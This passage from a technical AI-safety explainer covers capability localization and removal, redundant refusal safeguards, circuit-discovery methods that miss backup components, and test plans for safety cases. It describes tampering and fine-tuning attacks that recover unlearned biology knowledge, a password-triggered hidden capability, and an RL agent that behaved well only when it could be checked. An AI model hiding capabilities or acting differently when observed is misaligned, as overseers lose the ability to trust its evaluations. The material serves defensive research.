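A model may also be able to derive removed information from what remains. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without certain articles, it could still answer some questions whose answers had appeared only in those articles. The same questions could still be answered when they switched off the articles' sink neurons instead. The arithmetic experiment shows how this could happen with a skill. A model that has lost multiplication but can still add could find 4 × 6 by adding four 6s, if it can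 write out the steps.

These studies mostly measured how well models predict text or answer short questions. They didn't test whether a model could recover a removed capability through long reasoning or a web search, as a current AI agent might. Small models would probably be bad at this, so recovery could become a bigger problem with scale even as localization improves.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt, because a model that has lost the knowledge can still follow a document containing it. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models are vulnerable to this and expect SGTM to be no better.

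### Deciding before pretraining

Filtering and localization both require developers to choose the subject before the most compute-intensive stage of training. If a new danger becomes apparent a year later, a model with modules for virology and cybersecurity has no module for it. Ghosal and colleagues' method lets developers choose among millions of sources later, but only in units they defined in advance. With distillation, developers don't have to choose the subject beforehand, which may justify the extra compute for dangers that nobody anticipated.

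It is also unclear whether these results would hold for leading companies' models. The largest model in any of these localization experiments has 5 billion parameters, while those companies' models are much larger and go through long post-training. Fine-tuning on conversations about biology, for instance, could put some of the removed knowledge back into the shared parameters.

### Localizing a behavior

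Cloud and colleagues also tried to localize a disposition. They trained an agent to move around a 5-by-5 grid, where they wanted it to reach a diamond and not a ghost. They could check which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those would be.

An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when the researchers could check and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't. With gradient routing, the agent had two small networks, one for the diamond and one for the ghost. Episodes that the researchers could check changed only the network for the target the agent had reached. After training, they used only the diamond network. With checks on 5% of episodes, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

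The result shows that localization can separate two tendencies that rewards alone failed to separate. But deception in a language model is much harder to label than reaching a ghost, which is a simple, visible event. The part of the model that remains after the deletion also has to behave sensibly on its own.

### One model with both kinds of shaping

None of these localization studies adds a redundant safeguard, and the studies that built backups for refusal all started from ordinary models with no localized capability. The two approaches would complement each other. Deleting a virology module wouldn't stop a model from following a dangerous protocol that a user pastes into the prompt, but a robust refusal could. If an attacker defeated the refusal, the deletion would still limit what the model could supply from memory.

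Training that switches off random neurons, like that of Xie and colleagues, might also interfere with localization. If the harmless examples in that training included biology, the rest of the network could learn to manage without the biology module, creating the stray copy that localization is meant to prevent. Leaving biology out of those examples would reduce that risk.

The safeguard could also come to depend on the module. A model might recognize a dangerous virology request partly through features that the virology module provides, and deleting the module would then weaken refusal. Training the refusal with the module switched off would force the model to recognize such requests without it. The developer would still need to test the refusal with the module on, because that version has the dangerous knowledge.

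## How can backups, or their absence, be verified?

One experiment can prove that a backup exists. If a model keeps refusing dangerous requests after researchers disable every refusal mechanism they know of, something else must be producing the refusals. But even many failed searches can't rule out a backup, because a later search might find one.

It is easier to verify redundancy that developers want than to rule out redundancy they don't want. A developer can show that refusal has a backup by demonstrating it, but showing that a capability is gone requires ruling out every route by which it could return. Suppose a model gives out a weapons recipe only when the prompt contains a password of 20 random tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in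 the known universe, so testers would never guess the password. If fine-tuning didn't expose the recipe either, the model would look as if it had never known it.

### Two mechanisms as an OR gate

Researchers usually look for the components behind a behavior one at a time, by ablating each one alone or estimating its importance from the gradient. Both methods can overlook a component that has a backup.

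Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why by treating a circuit as a combination of three logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share. They built a toy version of each gate from two attention heads, whose combined output x passes through one of these functions:

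AND: ReLU(x − 1)

OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ADDER: ReLU(x)

Each head outputs 1, except that the second head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The table shows what happens when someone switches the heads off:

| Gate | Both heads on | First head off | Second head off | Both heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Switching off one head at a time reveals both heads of the AND and ADDER gates but neither head of the OR gate. The gradient misses the OR heads too, because x is 2 when both heads are on, and the OR function is flat there. A search that tests components in turn and leaves off any that seem useless will find one of the two OR heads, depending on the search order.

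*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) identifies a group of components in sequence-sorting transformers. Ablating one of them alone lowered accuracy by only 3.1% on average, but ablating them all together lowered it by 43.8%.

OR gates also explain how a circuit can be faithful without being complete. A faithful circuit can perform the task without the rest of the network, while a complete one contains everything that helps perform it. One head from an OR gate is enough for a faithful circuit, so a search that favors small circuits will leave out the other head. If a developer then deletes the circuit to remove the behavior, the omitted head can still produce it.

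The reverse experiment, restoration, does find OR gates. Researchers run the model on an altered prompt that leads to a different answer, then restore the components' original values one at a time. In the toy model, both heads start off. Switching on either head of the OR gate raises the output from 0 to 1, but switching on one head of the AND gate changes nothing. Connections found only by restoration therefore belong to OR gates, those found only by ablation belong to AND gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This sorting works only if the two tests keep about the same number of connections.

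Chen, Yang and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-2 small and the sentence about Mary and John. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups. Deleting the circuits found with both tests did more damage than deleting circuits of the same size found by ablation alone.

Restoration finds duplicates that are already active in the intact model, but it can miss backups that are inactive there, because it restores their original values, which are close to zero.

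### A backup that looks idle

Earlier sections mentioned a proof by Gong and colleagues that a dormant backup can look exactly like a component that does nothing. Their example is a network whose logits are

base + (q + (1 − q)a) × w,

where w is the support for the right answer and a is the backup's activation. The value of q is 1 while the primary components work and 0 once someone removes them. A second, idle component has the same activation as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula.

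In the intact model, q = 1 and the bracket equals 1 for any value of a. The backup and the idle component then have the same activation, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. Once the primary components are gone, however, the bracket equals a, and ablating the backup removes all the support for the answer.

### Conditional co-ablation

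The way around this problem is to measure each component twice. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, starts with a primary set of components that researchers already know to be important. It ablates every other component once in the intact model and once with the primary set removed, and calculates

score = effect with the primary set removed − effect in the intact model.

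A component scores zero if it is idle or matters equally in both conditions. A backup gets a positive score because its effect grows.

The effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Ablating a head in the intact model lowers the first token's logit by 0.25, for an effect of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.01. With the primary set removed, the same ablation lowers the logit by 1, for an effect of 0.16, so the head's score is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

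Scoring all 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three name movers took about 6 seconds on one GPU. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took 6 minutes.

Gong and colleagues tested the method by checking how highly it ranked the eight documented backup name movers. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking would give an AUC of about 0.5.

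| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect after removing three wrong heads | 0.40 |

The wrong heads in the last row came from sets that did about as much damage as removing the name movers, so damage alone doesn't identify the backups. The comparison between the two conditions matters more than how the effect is measured, since a gradient method that made the same comparison scored 0.938.

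Despite an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and only six were in the top 20. A developer who deleted the top eight heads would leave the other four backups in place.

The researchers also tested whether the top eight heads could complete the circuit. They removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, and compared how much each lost. The two losses differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups and by 0.24 after they added the top eight. The gap for the documented circuit was 0.30. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but found few of the documented backups, so a small gap does not prove that a method has found the right heads.

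Results from other models are harder to interpret because nobody has documented their backups. In eight models, the researchers removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, plus ten more selected by the method being tested. The ten from conditional co-ablation always did more damage than random heads, averaging 6.7 times as much, but an attribution method that uses only the intact model averaged 6.9 times. Damage of any kind raises the score on this test, so it doesn't show how well either method finds backups.

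Real backups also leave traces in the intact model, unlike the backup in the proof. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers identified backup heads with an AUC of 0.93. The proof rules out a guarantee based on standard measurements of the intact model, but these traces can still narrow the search.

The main limitation is that someone has to supply the primary set. The set needn't be complete, since starting with one name mover instead of three also gave an AUC of 0.94. But a developer who suspects that a model has a deceptive disposition, and has found no mechanism for it, has no primary set to supply. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) partly addresses this by grouping heads using only the model's weights. Ablating these groups in six models revealed redundant heads that tests of single heads had missed.

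Finding one backup doesn't rule out others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior if the network is roughly linear near the inputs and the right answer leads by a clear margin. Developers can add each backup they find to the primary set and repeat the scan, but a scan that finds nothing new doesn't prove that no backups remain.

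### Too many combinations to test

Testing every combination of components would avoid the need for a primary set, but the number of combinations grows too fast as their size increases. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At the speed of the scans above, testing all the triples would take less than three hours. But the name movers and their documented backups total eleven heads, and testing all of the roughly 9 quadrillion sets of that size would take about 6 million years. In Llama-3.1-8B, testing the triples alone would take a year. Backups can also consist of neurons or directions, which would add more combinations to test.

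Testing random sets of components doesn't establish whether backups exist. *AtP* (2024), a paper on finding important components quickly, ablates random subsets and compares the damage from those that include a given component with the damage from those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component the search missed. The method relies on the effects of separate components roughly adding up, but the effects of a component and its backup don't.

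Suppose three components duplicate one another, and losing all three does damage of 5. If each random subset of removed components includes any given component with probability 0.1, it includes both of the other two duplicates only 1% of the time. The estimated effect of each duplicate is then 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. That estimate is reasonable for the loss of one component alone, but it doesn't reveal the much larger damage from losing all three.

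### A test plan for a wanted behavior

To verify a backup for refusal, a developer should begin by disabling each known mechanism alone, and then in combination. Ten known directions can be disabled in 1,023 ways, alone or together, so testing each way with 200 harmful prompts takes 204,600 answers, which is feasible. The combinations that leave only one direction active are especially useful because they test whether that direction alone is enough to produce refusal.

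The test has to distinguish refusal from general damage. A model that produces gibberish gives no harmful answers, so a careless grader could conclude that the safeguard survived. The developer should check that the replies are real refusals and that the damaged model still answers harmless questions.

Tests on unrelated tasks also matter when refusal fails after a joint ablation, because they help show whether the ablation damaged refusal specifically or something the whole model depends on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that ablating one task's circuit can damage an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific, but the neurons in them varied a lot from one example to the next.

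A behavior that survives ablation is evidence of a backup only if the ablation worked. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that disabling the attention heads that seemed to represent gene regulation did not worsen the predictions of a model of gene activity. To check this null result, the researchers confirmed that the ablation had changed the model's internal activity, and they got the same result from two other kinds of intervention. For refusal, a developer could check the ablation method by applying it to an ordinary model whose refusal is known to collapse under ablation.

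Next, the developer should search the damaged model for whatever still produces refusals, disable that too, and continue until refusal fails or the search finds nothing more. The developer should repeat the search with different kinds of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified on one version of a task often failed on another, even for the task with Mary and John. A backup that works for plain English requests may likewise be missing for requests in another language or requests to write code.

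As noted earlier, the developer has to repeat these tests after every significant update.

### A test plan for a removed capability

The basic way to check whether a capability has been removed is to measure how much training brings it back, and compare that with how much training a model that never saw the material needs to learn it. Deeb and Roger point out that without this comparison, the number of training steps can't show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone.

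*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows how misleading recovery can be without a baseline. In image classifiers trained from scratch without one of ten classes, one relearning attack raised accuracy on the missing class from 0% to between 20% and 89%. Classifiers that had been trained on the class and then unlearned it with a method called SCRUB reached only 1% to 65%. These figures alone would wrongly suggest that the classifiers never trained on the class had retained more information about it.

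Most developers can't afford to train a second large model without the hazardous material. They could instead train two smaller models, one with the material and one without, and test the removal method on those. They could also use Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains the model on some of the deleted facts and tests whether it recovers the others.

Comparisons between removal methods should start from the same accuracy, as Xiao and colleagues recommend. If one model rises from 20% to 40% during retraining and another from 35% to 45%, the second has the smaller increase but the higher final accuracy.

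A single failed attempt at retraining is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on hazardous biology, and none prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. With learning rates below 0.000001, retraining still hadn't converged after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only those rates might have wrongly concluded that the removal had worked.

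Developers can also train a model to do well on the relearning test. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to slow relearning. Slow relearning may then reflect resistance to one training procedure rather than missing knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. By searching more widely over learning rates and training times, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

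Testers therefore need several ways of eliciting the capability. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and attacked the results with five methods that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and four of the methods, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
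|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect when tested with prompts, but tampering recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The tamper attack resistance method withstood the attacks best, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, so the attacks aren't independent tests, and a model that resists one will often resist similar ones.

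The tests should cover the model that users will receive. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) argues that a score taken right after unlearning measures how deeply the knowledge is suppressed, not whether later training will bring it back. Quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits, need tests too. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail at 4 bits per weight, and warns regulators who might rely on unlearning for safety certification. The earlier advice to retest after every edit therefore also applies to later training and compression.

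### What a failed search is worth

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to recover a capability and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For n attempts, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
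|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, since attackers can keep trying.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made. Testing 300 random English questions provides no limit for questions in Korean, for fine-tuning, or for an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately.

Failed attempts are weaker evidence when they are similar to each other. If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and an idea either works in every wording or in none, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate is 26%. Grading mistakes also weaken the result. If the grader misses one success in five, the limit for 300 independent attempts rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. If the developer used the same prompts to improve the removal, the failure of those prompts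 is little evidence that new ones would fail.

The same arithmetic is even less helpful when searching through combinations of components. If 300 random triples of heads in GPT-2 small are harmless, up to 1% of all triples, or about 4,800, could still be critical. If only one triple is critical, 300 random tests have a 0.06% chance of including it.

A directed search can provide stronger evidence if researchers know how often it finds a backup that exists. They could measure this in models they have trained to have backups. Suppose a search finds 75% of such backups and never raises a false alarm. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup exists, a search that finds nothing lowers that to 20%. A second search that finds nothing lowers it to about 6%, but only if the two searches miss backups for unrelated reasons. Two searches that look only at attention heads, for example,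 will both miss a backup in an MLP layer.

### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The tests described here can support claims in a safety case about backups and capability removal, as long as each claim specifies the model version, the kind of damage or attack, and the prompts.

A developer might claim that a model still refuses when a particular combination of directions is ablated. If 2 of 200 randomly chosen harmful prompts draw harmful answers, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind is below about 3.1%. To claim this for the most damaging combination, the developer should identify that combination with one set of prompts and measure the rate with another, because choosing the worst result from 1,023 combinations would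 distort an estimate based on the same prompts.

For a removed capability, the claim might be that, within a stated number of examples and training steps, no tested attack recovered more of the capability than it taught a model that had never seen the material. The strongest localization results described earlier nearly support this claim for small models, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that the knowledge is gone.

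Che and colleagues suggest testing models against attacks stronger than users can carry out, just as engineers allow for unknown stresses by designing buildings to hold several times their expected load. For example, a company that doesn't release its weights could still require its model to withstand fine-tuning. In the researchers' experiments, fine-tuning usually recovered more capability than the best prompt attack, so it gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover. This may not hold for kinds of prompts they didn't try.

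### What anyone can prove

Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data guarantees a result identical to what training would have produced if the data had never been there, as *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) notes. The paper also bounds how much retraining can reduce accuracy, but only for losses shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. The losses of large neural networks don't have this shape. Retraining a language model would also mean repeating its pretraining, and the guarantee covers only the data the developer identified.

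Mathematical proofs about circuits are possible for some networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that checks a property for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. They fix the rest of the network at constant values and prove that

|circuit's output − full network's output| ≤ δ

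throughout the region, where δ is a small tolerance. If the circuit contains none of the primary components, such a proof would establish that a backup works for every input in the region.

They also show that testing components one at a time can make them look more necessary than they are. For example, a circuit might combine A, B and a second copy of B with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two Bs cancel, so the output is A. Removing only one B breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves its output unchanged.

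To prove that no circuit for a capability remains, researchers would need what Hadad and colleagues call a blocking set, a group of components whose removal disables every circuit that can perform the task. Their experiments used standard image-recognition networks. Prompts are harder to cover than images because rewording a request isn't a small numerical change to the input, so a proof that covers small changes to one prompt might not apply to a paraphrase.
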